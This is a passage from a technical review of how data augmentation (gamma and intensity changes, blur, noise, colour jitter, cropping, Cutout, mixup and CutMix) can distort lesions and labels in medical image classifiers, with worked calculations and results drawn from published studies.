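In a second experiment, Elgendi and colleagues retrained one of their earlier models on the 100-image dataset and tested it on 5,854 X-rays. The original training had included rotations of up to three degrees and enlargement by up to a factor of two. The model was right on 93.42% of the test images with that augmentation and 97.95% without it. This difference is far larger than chance would explain, since only the unaugmented model was right on 346 images and only the augmented one on 81. But just 58 of the test images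 showed COVID-19, so a program that always answered "no COVID-19" would have scored 99.0%, better than either model. The accuracy figures therefore don't show which model was better at finding the disease. The experiment is also a poor test of small rotations, because enlargement by a factor of two can push much of the chest out of the frame.

Other groups reported the opposite result. *Preliminary Stages for COVID-19 Detection Using Image Processing* describes a study that used scaling and rotation to enlarge its set of chest X-rays fivefold and found better performance. Another study reached 98% accuracy with rotation, scaling and shifts, but that score alone does not show what augmentation contributed.

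To explain their result, Elgendi and colleagues argue that geometric augmentation adds no benefit because the cloudy areas that COVID-19 causes on an X-ray have no particular shape, size or location. The same premise could equally support the conclusion that augmentation helps, because if a cloudy area means the same thing wherever it lies and however it is turned, then moving and turning it preserves the label. Simard and colleagues wrote that transformed copies may improve performance in this situation, where data are scarce and the task has such invariance.

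Their explanation would be more convincing if the training images already showed the opacities in every position, leaving nothing for augmentation to add. That is hard to believe with only 50 COVID-19 images in the smallest dataset. The anatomy around the opacities is a more likely cause. The ribs, heart and diaphragm have a fixed arrangement on a chest X-ray, and a network trained on chests turned by up to 90 degrees must learn to recognise opacities against backgrounds that hardly ever occur in a hospital. Eight passes through a few hundred images give it little time to learn this.

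## Gamma, contrast, blur and noise

Intensity augmentation changes pixel values without moving the pixels. Brightness, contrast and gamma changes apply one rule to every pixel in the image, noise adds a random amount to each pixel's value, and blur mixes each pixel's value with those of its neighbours. The harm these changes can do depends on what the values mean, which differs between CT, MRI and colour images.

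### What the pixel values mean

CT software converts the X-ray absorption at each point, μ, to Hounsfield units (HU):

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \cdot \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

Water is therefore 0 HU and air −1000. Fat lies around −100, liver around 60 and dense bone above 500. Some diagnoses depend on these values. An adrenal tumour that measures below 10 HU contains a lot of fat and is almost certainly benign. Blood that collects between the skull and the brain measures about 75 to 100 HU in the first hours and 35 to 40 after ten days to two weeks, so its value helps to date the bleed.

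Scanner voltage and reconstruction settings shift Hounsfield values (HU) somewhat, and an injected contrast agent is meant to raise them. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent brightens the liver by at least 50 HU about a minute after injection, and that the effect varies widely between patients because it is sensitive to timing.

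Conventional MRI has no such scale. The signal depends on the scanner, the receiver coil and the settings, so a value of 400 means nothing on its own. Radiologists look at whether a spot is brighter or darker than the tissue around it. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) explains that the nnU-Net framework therefore rescales each MRI scan by its own mean and standard deviation. It uses one shared mean and standard deviation for all CT scans in a dataset, which keeps their values comparable.

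In a colour image, each pixel has three values, and the diagnosis can depend on their proportions. Most tissue slides get their colours from two dyes, hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the surrounding material pink. In skin photographs, the colours come from pigment and blood, and the lamp and camera add their own tint.

### A gamma change on CT

To apply a gamma change, a program rescales the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and raises each one to a power:

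$$v' = v^{\gamma}$$

A γ above 1 darkens the image and a γ below 1 brightens it. Pixel values of 0 and 1 don't change, and those in between change by different amounts.

CT programs usually do the rescaling within a window, a range of Hounsfield values that shows the organ of interest well. They set everything below the window to 0 and everything above it to 1. For a window from −160 to 240 HU, which suits the soft tissues of the abdomen,

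$$v = \frac{\text{HU} + 160}{400}$$

and water sits at 160/400 = 0.4. With γ = 1.5 it moves to 0.4^1.5 ≈ 0.253, which corresponds to −59 HU. With γ = 0.7 it moves to about 0.527, or 51 HU. The same calculation for two other tissues gives the following values.

| Tissue | Original HU | After γ = 0.7 | After γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | −100 | −54 | −137 |
| Water, as in a simple cyst | 0 | 51 | −59 |
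| Liver without contrast agent | 60 | 103 | 3 |

The darkened cyst has a value in the range of fat, at least by the looser published definitions, and the brightened cyst has a value typical of soft tissue. The darkened liver has almost the same value as cyst fluid. A network that relied on absolute values could misclassify a cyst as another tissue.

Fat stays darker than the cyst, though, and the cyst stays darker than the liver, whatever γ the program draws. A network that compares a lesion with its surroundings can therefore still recognise a cyst, and the cyst's label is still reasonable. But a label based on a threshold can stop matching the image. An adrenal nodule of 20 HU needs further tests, but γ = 1.08 lowers it to about 9 HU, on the benign side of the 10 HU limit, so the label no longer fits the nodule's intensity.

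Developers use changes of this size routinely. *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography* (2025) lists the intensity changes that nnU-Net made by default in a study of heart CT:

| Change | Share of training copies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20% | variance 0 to 0.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 20% | σ from 0.5 to 1 |
| Brightness | 15% | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.25 |
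| Contrast | 15% | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Gamma | 30% | γ from 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Gamma on the inverted image | 10% | γ from 0.7 to 1.5 |

If these draws are independent, about 71% of the copies get at least one of the changes and 37% get a gamma change. The worked example used the two ends of the gamma range, so most shifts are smaller than the ones it shows.

*Scaling Down to Scale Up* draws γ from an even wider range, about 0.61 to 1.65, and calls it narrow enough to keep Hounsfield values clinically valid. In the window used above, those limits would move water to about 70 and −72 HU. A wider window makes the shift larger. In a window from −1000 to 1000 HU, water has a normalized value of 0.5, and γ = 1.5 moves it to −293 HU, far below fat. Absolute values seem unlikely to remain valid under such changes, though relative ones may.

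Gamma also changes how strongly neighbouring tissues stand out from each other. For two tissues with similar values near *v*, it multiplies their difference by the slope of the curve,

$$\frac{dv'}{dv} = \gamma\, v^{\gamma-1}$$

At *v* = 0.1 and γ = 1.5, the slope is 1.5 × 0.316 ≈ 0.47. This *v* corresponds to −120 HU, so a faint streak of inflammation in abdominal fat loses about half of its contrast. For the same γ, the slope passes 1 at *v* ≈ 0.44, and tissues brighter than that gain contrast. Brightening has the opposite effect, so it makes lesions in bright organs harder to see. For example, a liver tumour of 80 HU in an enhanced liver of 100 HU differs from it by 20 HU. The difference shrinks to 16 with γ = 0.7 and grows to 24 with γ = 1.5.

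Adding brightness causes a problem that gamma avoids. If the scan has already been clipped to the window, so that air in the bowel has the value 0, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives that air the value of fat, −120 HU. Østmo and colleagues criticise this order of operations, which they found in three leading segmentation frameworks, including nnU-Net. They accept shifting raw Hounsfield values before clipping, because those values vary between scans and patients.

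### Reversible and irreversible changes

A gamma change can look drastic without destroying information. Raising the new value to the power 1/γ restores the old one exactly:

$$v = (v')^{1/\gamma}$$

A network does not receive γ, so it would have to infer the change from tissues whose normal values are predictable, such as fat and bone. This is possible on a whole abdominal slice, but on a crop that contains only the lesion, the same grey could be a darkened solid nodule or an unaltered cyst.

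Clipping, rounding and noise all make the change irreversible. Once a program has cut the scan to the window above, −200 and −900 HU are both 0, and no gamma adjustment can separate them again. Rounding also merges dark grey levels. In an ordinary image file with 256 grey levels, γ = 1.5 turns levels 0 to 3 into 0 and levels 4 to 8 into 1. A lesion disappears if its grey levels and those of its background all fall within one of these groups. Programs that keep decimal values throughout training avoid the loss from rounding.

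The effect of noise depends on when the program adds it. When gamma darkens the image, it reduces both the lesion's contrast and the noise already in the scan, so the lesion stands out from that noise about as well as before. Noise added after the darkening is not reduced, so the lesion stands out less.

Added noise can hide a lesion even without gamma. Independent noise combines as the square root of the summed squares. Take a tumour that is 20 HU darker than the liver around it, on a scan whose noise has a standard deviation of 15 HU. Adding noise of 20 HU raises the total to

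$$\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25\ \text{HU}$$

and the ratio of contrast to noise falls from 1.33 to 0.8. A tumour that covers 100 pixels remains easy to find, because averaging over them reduces independent noise tenfold. A lesion of one or two pixels has no such protection. The noisy copy may still be a fair training example, since a CT scan at a lower X-ray dose would look much the same and the patient would still have the tumour.

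Blur is the most destructive of these operations for small structures. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

where *P* is the distance in pixels from one stripe to the next. With σ = 1, the upper end of nnU-Net's range, stripes 20 pixels apart keep 95% of their contrast, stripes 4 pixels apart keep 29%, and stripes 2 pixels apart keep 0.7%. In theory, a program could sharpen the image again by dividing by the same factor. But if the finest stripes originally varied by 20 grey levels, they now vary by about a seventh of a level, and rounding or a trace of noise removes them for good. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns that excessive filtering can remove lesion borders, blood vessels and pigment networks from skin images. The same filter does the same damage when a developer uses it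 as augmentation.

### Liver tumours on CT

Østmo and colleagues expected intensity augmentation to hurt performance on CT because it disturbs calibrated values. They trained networks to outline liver tumours in scans of patients who had received a contrast agent, adding one intensity change at a time to geometric augmentation. Some networks worked on single slices (2D) and others on volumes (3D). The table gives average tumour Dice scores, first on held-out scans from the training dataset and then on an external dataset.

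| Intensity change | Held-out, 2D | Held-out, 3D | External, 2D | External, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.445 | 0.577 |
| Gamma | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.480 | 0.567 |
| Gamma on the inverted image | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.477 | 0.568 |
| Contrast | 0.630 | 0.668 | 0.428 | 0.553 |
| Brightness, multiplied | 0.628 | 0.650 | 0.426 | 0.516 |
| Brightness, added | 0.632 | 0.688 | 0.455 | 0.603 |

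Gamma helped the 2D networks on external scans and slightly lowered the scores of the 3D networks. Changing contrast or multiplying brightness gave scores below the baseline in all four columns. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which were 0.08 to 0.13 on the held-out scans and 0.03 to 0.07 on the external ones.

Combining the changes gave a better result in a separate experiment with 3D networks, where nnU-Net's sequence of contrast, brightness and gamma changes raised the average Dice score on three external datasets from 0.507 to 0.544, 0.600 to 0.606 and 0.305 to 0.373. In the earlier paper *View it like a radiologist* (2023), gamma raised Dice from 0.219 to 0.383 on one set of difficult liver scans, but made almost no difference on difficult scans from another dataset (0.231 without it and 0.229 with it).

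The effect of the contrast agent varies between patients, which may explain why altering the Hounsfield values can help. Healthy liver may measure 85 HU in one patient and 140 in another, so a network that has memorised exact values will fail on unusual scans. Østmo and colleagues suggest that altering the values discourages this reliance. When they shifted and scaled the intensities, the share of tumours that the networks found rose from 0.735 to 0.778, but the share of the networks' marked regions that were real tumours fell from 0.624 to 0.559.

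These results come from segmentation, so they provide little evidence about labels that depend on a Hounsfield threshold. Intensity changes would probably do more harm in the adrenal example. For contrast-enhanced scans, though, the results are evidence against a general ban on intensity changes. Østmo and colleagues propose choosing the window at random, which is closer to how real scans vary.

### MRI and the pancreatic cyst study

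A gamma change is easier to defend on conventional MRI than on CT because the grey values are not calibrated. Two scanners may show the same brain with different brightness and contrast, and radiologists adjust the display themselves. Gamma also keeps the order of the grey values, so a lesion that was brighter than its surroundings stays brighter. But a gamma change would falsify MRI maps of physical quantities, such as the rate at which water diffuses through tissue, because their values have units, as CT values do.

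Gamma changes can reduce a lesion's contrast even on conventional MRI. In *Local Gamma Augmentation for Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation on MRI* (2024), a γ below 1 made the damaged tissue on a stroke patient's scan stand out more from the healthy brain, and a γ above 1 made it stand out less. This agrees with the slope formula if both tissues lie in the darker part of the range. Strong darkening could hide a faint stroke while the scan keeps its positive label.

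Pattilachan and colleagues reported an early test of ready-made augmentation on MRI. Their network sorted scans by whether the patient had no, low-grade or high-grade intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasm, a type of pancreatic cyst that can become cancerous. They tested five automatic augmentation policies, which pick transformations at random or by search and were designed for photographs, and compared them with training without these policies. They also tested one of the five, RandAugment, with its intensity operations removed.

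| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.7% ± 9.4 |
| RandAugment | 55.3% ± 9.3 |
| RandAugment, geometric operations only | 61.7% ± 8.4 |
| AutoAugment | 51.0% ± 10.3 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 55.3% ± 12.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 51.8% ± 9.3 |
| AugMix | 54.6% ± 8.2 |

All five policies scored below the baseline, and removing the intensity operations from RandAugment recovered the whole loss, which suggests that those operations caused it. Pattilachan and colleagues attribute the loss to distortion and lost texture, but they did not measure texture.

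The evidence is thin. The paper is very short and gives neither the number of scans nor the number of training runs. It calls the drops significant without reporting a statistical test. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs, each average has a standard error of about 3 points. The gap from the baseline is then only about 1.5 times its standard error for RandAugment (6.4 points) and about 2.4 times for AutoAugment (10.7 points). The agreement between the five policies adds some support, but they share many operations, so they are not independent tests.

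The result also cannot be attributed to gamma or mild brightness changes. RandAugment's standard list includes solarising, which inverts every pixel above a threshold, and posterising, which reduces the number of grey levels. Fluid is bright on many MRI scans of the pancreas, so a cyst might have an intensity of 0.9 and tissue 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Solarising with a threshold of 0.5 changes the cyst to 0.1 and leaves the tissue at 0.4, so the cyst becomes the darker of the two. Gamma never reverses the order of intensities. The study is therefore a good argument against using an augmentation policy designed for photographs on MRI unchanged, but a weak one against intensity augmentation as a whole.

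### Blur and brightness in breast and knee images

Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification*, tried individual augmentations on two datasets, one of 780 breast ultrasound images and one of 1,021 knee MRI examinations used to detect tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. Flips, rotations and other affine transformations slightly raised AUROC on the validation images. Gaussian blur and colour jitter, which randomly changes colour settings, lowered it. Because the images were greyscale, colour jitter affected only brightness and contrast.

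Frees and colleagues suspect that blur and jitter obscure small differences in tissue density or fluid. For breast cancer, they suggest that because malignant growths often have rough edges, blur might lead to false "benign" diagnoses by making the growths look smooth and oval. The heatmaps from their best breast model, which mark the areas that most influenced a prediction, often highlighted the edge of the lesion. That fits the idea that edges matter, but the researchers did not test whether blurred edges caused the drop.

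The direction of the error is also doubtful. Only the training images were blurred, and a smoothed cancer kept its label "malignant". As with other erased signs of disease, training on such images should lead to false alarms, in this case on smooth, oval benign lesions. The network might instead stop using the edge as a clue, and then both miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. Counting the two kinds of error separately, with and without blur, would show which happens.

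The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The validation sets contained only 117 breast images and 153 knee examinations, so a small change in AUROC could easily be due to chance. The paper also describes the knee labels inconsistently, as ligament tears in some places and meniscus tears in others.

### Colour as diagnosis and as signature

In *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026) used only flips and small rotations on images of skin lesions, because dermatologists use colour as a diagnostic criterion. For slides of bowel tissue they added colour jitter, so that the network would not learn the stain in place of the tissue. They acknowledge that other researchers have found colour jitter helpful for detecting melanoma. They compared networks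 but did not vary the augmentation for either type of image, so the comparison does not show whether either choice was right.

Colour jitter needs caution on skin photographs because colour can help identify a lesion. Lesions made of blood vessels may look red or purple, and basal cell carcinoma can show blue-grey structures. The jitter that Shehu and colleagues used on tissue images changes hue by up to 0.05, which under the usual convention is 18 degrees on the colour wheel. On a skin photograph, that could shift dark red towards brown and make a vascular lesion look more like a pigmented mole. But lamps and cameras also tint the whole picture, and a network trained on photographs taken under one lamp may fail on those taken under another. The skin review therefore accepts colour changes that stay within clinically realistic ranges.

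In *Beyond Morphology*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) measured how much colour alone can reveal about stained tissue. They removed all information about shape by discarding every pixel's position and keeping only summaries of the colours, such as the average and spread of each channel. They then used simple classifiers to identify the tissue or the diagnosis from these summaries, and scored the results by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged across classes.

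| Task | Best balanced accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Breast, benign or malignant, 100× magnification | 89% | 50% |
| Breast, benign or malignant, 200× magnification | 39% | 50% |
| Breast, four cancer subtypes, 40× magnification | 38% | 25% |
| Bowel, nine tissue types | 74% | 11% |

At 100× magnification, colour alone separated most benign from malignant samples. At 200×, all twelve combinations of features and classifiers scored only 30% to 39%. Kheiri and colleagues describe these scores as close to chance, but guessing would give 50%, and a lack of colour information would not push scores so far below that. Either the relation between colour and cancer was different in the test images, or there was an error in the data or the table.

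Kheiri and colleagues give two explanations for the successes. Malignant nuclei often contain more DNA and absorb more hematoxylin, so cancer can look darker and bluer. But each laboratory has its own staining recipe and scanner, so if most samples of one cancer come from one hospital, the colour identifies the hospital. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A network would be right to use the colour of malignant nuclei, but if it relied on a hospital's staining and scanner, it would fail on slides from elsewhere.

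Both camps can therefore have good reasons. *TAP-Path* avoids strong recolouring to protect the diagnostic clue, while supporters of colour augmentation want to break the link between colour and laboratory. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) reports that staining differences make models from one hospital do worse on slides from another, and cites a 2019 study by Tellez and colleagues in which random stain changes improved performance on new data. That method separates each pixel's colour into amounts of dye and then varies those amounts, which keeps the results closer to real stains than free changes of hue. *MorphGen* (2025) describes an evaluation in which such augmentation gave better results on external test sets than stain normalisation alone, which recolours all slides to match a reference.

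Varying the amount of dye can still remove some of the disease signal. If a program strengthens the hematoxylin on a benign slide, every nucleus becomes darker, as in many cancers, but the label remains "benign". On a slide with both healthy and malignant cells, the malignant nuclei stay darker than their neighbours, so a network can still compare them. A small patch filled entirely with tumour has no healthy nuclei for comparison, so the network must rely more on the shape and arrangement of the nuclei. This may lower accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training slides and raise it at others, so testing only on slides from that hospital can make useful colour augmentation look harmful.

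## Cropping, masking and mixing

Flips, warps and intensity changes keep most of the scan in view. Cropping and masking remove part of it, and mixing combines it with another patient's scan.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resized crop | one image | a random rectangle of it, resized to the standard size | unchanged |
| Cutout, Random Erasing | one image | the same image with a rectangle blanked out | unchanged |
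| Mixup | two images | a weighted average of the two, pixel by pixel | the same weighted average of the two labels |
| CutMix | two images | one image with a rectangle from the other pasted in | an average weighted by area |

These methods work well on photographs. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard network trained on ImageNet with ordinary crops and flips misclassified 23.7% of the validation photographs. Adding Cutout lowered the error to 22.9%, mixup to 22.6% and CutMix to 21.4%. But the subject of a photograph usually fills much of the frame, so part of it survives most crops and masks, while a small lesion may be removed entirely.

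### How often a crop misses the lesion

A random resized crop cuts a rectangle from a random place in the image and resizes it to the network's input size. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, *RandomResizedCrop* keeps between 8% and 100% of the image's area by default. The cropped copy keeps the original label regardless of what the rectangle contains.

If a lesion is small enough to treat as a point and is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, the chance that a crop includes it equals the share of the image the crop keeps. A crop that keeps a quarter of the image therefore has a 75% chance of missing the lesion. If the program draws the crop's area uniformly from PyTorch's default range, the crop keeps 54% of the image on average and misses the lesion about 46% of the time.

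The risk that a random crop removes a lesion depends on where the lesion lies. A crop half as wide and half as high as the image always includes the exact centre, because the crop has to fit inside the frame. It includes a point a tenth of the way in from two adjacent edges only 4% of the time. For a randomly placed square lesion a tenth as wide as the image, 58% of these crops miss it entirely, 22% cut through it and 20% contain all of it.

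Milder crops can be safe when the anatomy is in a predictable place. *ThoraX-PriorNet* (2022) aligned chest X-rays with an average of 2,000 normal ones, then took crops of 512 by 512 pixels from images of 586 by 586. Each crop kept about three quarters of the area and still covered the regions of interest, and the model did better with cropping than without. *Boosted EfficientNet* (2020), which used small patches of lymph node tissue, restricted cropping to the area around the center of each patch. The features that reveal a metastasis lay mainly in the central ninth, and ordinary crops could cut them off.

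Random crops also provide paired views for pretraining without labels. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) found cropping the most effective standard transformation in this pretraining for two lung tasks, even though some crops cut out the sign of disease.

### What erased lesions do to the predictions

The earlier example, in which augmentation hid a fifth of the tumours, extends to any share *q* of lost lesions. Half the patients are again diseased, and the erased copies look exactly like copies of healthy scans. The program crops healthy scans too, so the crop itself gives nothing away. Among the copies with no visible lesion, the share with a "diseased" label is

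$$p = \frac{0.5q}{0.5q + 0.5} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

A network cannot tell these copies apart, so it must give them all the same score *s*. The usual loss for classification is −ln *s* for a diseased label and −ln(1 − *s*) for a healthy one, which averages

$$-p \ln s - (1-p)\ln(1-s)$$

This is smallest when *s* = *p*. For *q* = 0.75, the best prediction for a normal-looking image is therefore 0.43. With PyTorch's default crops it is about 0.32.

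An image with a visible lesion still scores 1, so AUROC stays perfect and only the probabilities are distorted. A developer could correct them by comparing the scores with the true labels on unaltered scans and rescaling the scores to match.

Faint lesions put more strain on the ranking. Suppose a faint shadow is *r* times as common in copies that still contain the lesion as in healthy copies. Without erasure, the best prediction for an image with the shadow is *r*/(1 + *r*). With erasure it is

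$$\frac{q + (1-q)r}{1 + q + (1-q)r}$$

For *r* = 3 and *q* = 0.75, the prediction falls from 75% to 60%, while the prediction for an image with no trace of disease rises from 0% to 43%. The formula increases with *r*, so a perfectly trained network would still rank the two images correctly. But the gap between them shrinks from 75 points to 17, and a network trained on a few hundred scans could easily make errors of that size.

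A fixed decision threshold can fail even when the ranking is perfect. If a normal-looking scan scores 0.43, this does no harm in a clinic that acts only on scores above 0.5. But a screening programme that wants to miss very few cancers might recall everyone above 0.2, which would include every healthy patient. The score also depends on how many patients in the training set are diseased. It rises to 0.64 if 70% are, but stays below 0.01 if only 1% are.

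Background cues can damage the ranking itself. Suppose hospital A supplied 60% of the diseased training scans but only 30% of the healthy ones, and its scanner leaves a recognisable grain that survives cropping. Without erasure, the grain doesn't help the network judge lesion-free images, because they are all healthy. With *q* = 0.75, the network lowers its loss by using the grain, and the best estimate of the probability of disease for a lesion-free image becomes 60% at hospital A and 30% elsewhere. A patient from another hospital who has the faint shadow gets 46%, and so ranks below a healthy patient at hospital A.

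Some background cues are informative. A lung tumour may come with fluid around the lung or enlarged lymph nodes. A crop that misses the tumour but includes these signs still fits its label, and training on it can teach the network something useful about the disease.

### Cutout and Random Erasing

Cutout sets a fixed-size square to zero at a random place in each training image. DeVries and Taylor designed it in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) to imitate partly hidden objects and to make networks use the whole context of an image instead of a few striking features. Their first version covered the features the network responded to most strongly, but squares in random places worked just as well, so they kept the simpler method.

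On photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy rose with the size of the square Cutout masks, then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. The best square was 16 pixels wide for a dataset with ten classes and 8 for one with a hundred. DeVries and Taylor suggest that fine distinctions depend more on small details and less on context. If they are right, Cutout is poorly suited to tasks where a small lesion determines the label, or needs very small squares for them.

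In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) changed only half of the images, filling a rectangle covering 2% to 40% of each one with random pixel values. These settings hide a point-like lesion in at most about one copy in ten, far fewer than the default crop. A mask also hides fewer such lesions than a crop of the same size, because a mask covering a quarter of the image hides about a quarter of them, while a crop that keeps a quarter of the image loses three quarters. With the quarter-size mask (*q* = 0.25), the best prediction for a normal-looking image is 0.2.

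Masking was originally meant to teach models to recognise partly hidden objects, such as a car behind a tree. That reason is weaker for medical scans. A CT slice is a cross-section, so nothing in it stands in front of anything else. Chest X-rays are closer to photographs because the heart, ribs and diaphragm overlap the lungs and can hide a nodule. But on either kind of scan, if a mask covers the only sign of disease, the label no longer fits the image. A developer who knows where the lesion is can place the masks elsewhere.

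### Mixup and the faded lesion

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, pointed out that ordinary augmentation ignores how examples from different classes relate to each other. Their method blends two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The program draws the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two thirds of the blends give one image more than 90% of the weight. On ImageNet, values of α from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, and large values led to underfitting, meaning the network could not fit even its training data well.

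Suppose the program blends 30% of a scan with a tumour and 70% of a healthy scan. The new label is 30% diseased. If the healthy scan shows even tissue at the same spot, the tumour keeps 30% of its contrast. The noise falls as well, because independent noise of equal strength in the two scans combines to

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.76$$

of its original level. The tumour therefore stands out about 39% as much as before. The ribs and blood vessels of the second patient may obscure it further. An obvious tumour will probably remain visible, but a faint one can disappear and leave a normal-looking image with a label of 30% diseased.

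The label is questionable even when the tumour stays visible. It gives a tumour shown at 30% of its contrast a 30% chance of being present, but a faint nodule on a real scan can be definite cancer. Training on such blends could lower the network's scores for faint lesions. Zhang and colleagues consider this gradual change between classes an advantage because it reduces erratic predictions on images that lie between the training examples.

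Results on chest CT are mixed. In *GeMix*, Carlesso, Patulea and colleagues (2025) trained three networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They compared training on 24,000 real slices with training on the same slices plus 30,000 mixup images. They scored the networks by macro-F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct, averaged over the classes.

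| Network | Real slices | Real slices and mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.902 | 0.898 |

Carlesso and colleagues write that mixup was consistently worse than real data alone, but their ResNet-50 result contradicts this. They used 3,000 test slices and don't report how much scores varied across repeated training runs, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence either way. Networks trained only on blended images did much worse, with scores of 0.54 to 0.60.

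### CutMix and labels by area

CutMix cuts a rectangle from image $x_B$ and pastes it into the same position in image $x_A$:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

The mask *M* is 1 where the pixel comes from $x_A$ and 0 where it comes from $x_B$, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. λ is the share of the area that comes from $x_A$. Yun and colleagues drew λ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and made the rectangle $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ wide and $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ high, where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the image.

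Labelling a mixed image by patch area is reasonable if each part of a scan contains a proportionate share of its subject, but a small tumour can lie entirely within one part. If a patch from a diseased scan misses the tumour and fills a quarter of a healthy scan, the lesion is fabricated in the label, because the resulting image is marked 25% diseased but contains no tumour.

It is worse when a patch from a healthy scan covers the tumour in a diseased one, because the result shows no tumour but is labelled 75% diseased. If the tumour is point-like and equally likely to lie anywhere, combining a healthy scan with a diseased one has four possible outcomes.

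| Scan that receives the patch | Tumour's position in the diseased scan | Chance | Tumour visible? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | outside the patch area | 75% | no | 25% diseased |
| Healthy | inside the patch area | 25% | yes | 25% diseased |
| Diseased | outside the patch area | 75% | yes | 75% diseased |
| Diseased | inside the patch area | 25% | no | 75% diseased |

If the task is to decide whether a tumour is present, all four labels are wrong, because the correct answers are 0 and 100%. Suppose half the scans show disease and the program pairs them at random, including healthy with healthy and diseased with diseased. The best prediction is then 26% for a mixed image without a tumour and 79% for one with a tumour. As with cropping, images with a tumour still score higher than those without, but CutMix distorts both scores, whereas cropping left the score for a visible lesion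 at 100%.

Segmentation avoids this problem if the program pastes the matching part of the outline along with the patch.

In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur on ImageNet photographs, using a segmentation model to outline the object named in each label. In 13.3% of the mixed images, the patch contained none of the labelled object from its source image, yet that object's class received 15.3% of the label on average. In another 3.7%, the patch completely covered the other image's labelled object, whose class still kept 45.4% of the label on average. For the smallest fifth of objects, the label included an invisible object 33% of the time.

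Nauen and colleagues then left the mixed images unchanged and weighted the labels by how much of each object was visible. The table gives average accuracy across three photograph datasets for two families of networks.

| Training | DeiT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 61.7% | 72.1% |
| CutMix, labels by area | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| CutMix, labels by visible object | 75.9% | 76.3% |

The corrected labels helped small objects most. They also brought the networks' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, as the calculation with tumours suggests. But most of the improvement over no mixing came from ordinary CutMix, despite its faulty labels. An augmentation that produces wrong labels may therefore still improve accuracy.

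Their correction needs an object to measure in each image, and a healthy scan has none. A simpler rule for tumour detection could label an image "diseased" if enough of the tumour is visible and "healthy" if none of it is, but the program would still need an outline of the tumour.

### Pap smears, skin lesions and breast tissue

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ABO-Med*, compared CutMix, mixup and Cutout on datasets of 917 images of cervical cells from Pap smears, 10,015 of skin lesions and 1,820 of breast tissue at 40× magnification. The task was few-shot classification, in which a network trains on some of the classes and then has to sort images from three new classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each.

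The baseline augmentation was random resized crops, flips and colour or brightness changes. Shi and colleagues also tested their own scheme, MedRAug, which picks operations at random from a separate list for each kind of image. The lists include changes such as rotation, brightness and contrast, but no masking or mixing. The table shows average accuracy over 600 test tasks.

| Images | Examples per class | Baseline | CutMix | Mixup | Cutout | MedRAug |
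|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smears | 3 | 81.5% | 71.4% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 83.1% |
| | 5 | 86.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 80.5% | 87.4% |
| | 10 | 87.6% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 90.5% |
| Skin lesions | 3 | 53.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| | 5 | 58.3% | 50.7% | 52.2% | 53.6% | 61.4% |
| | 10 | 63.7% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% |
| Breast tissue | 3 | 55.4% | 61.2% | 62.4% | 62.3% | 65.8% |
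| | 5 | 69.1% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 72.6% |
| | 10 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 80.2% |

The paper heads the smallest setting "1-shot", but the baseline scores match its three-example results elsewhere, so the heading is probably a mistake.

CutMix, mixup and Cutout lowered accuracy in every setting on Pap smears and skin lesions, by as much as 14 points. On breast tissue, they raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points with three examples per class, made little difference with five, and lowered it by 2 to 3 points with ten. Shi and colleagues suggest that mixing and masking may disrupt important visual patterns in medical images.

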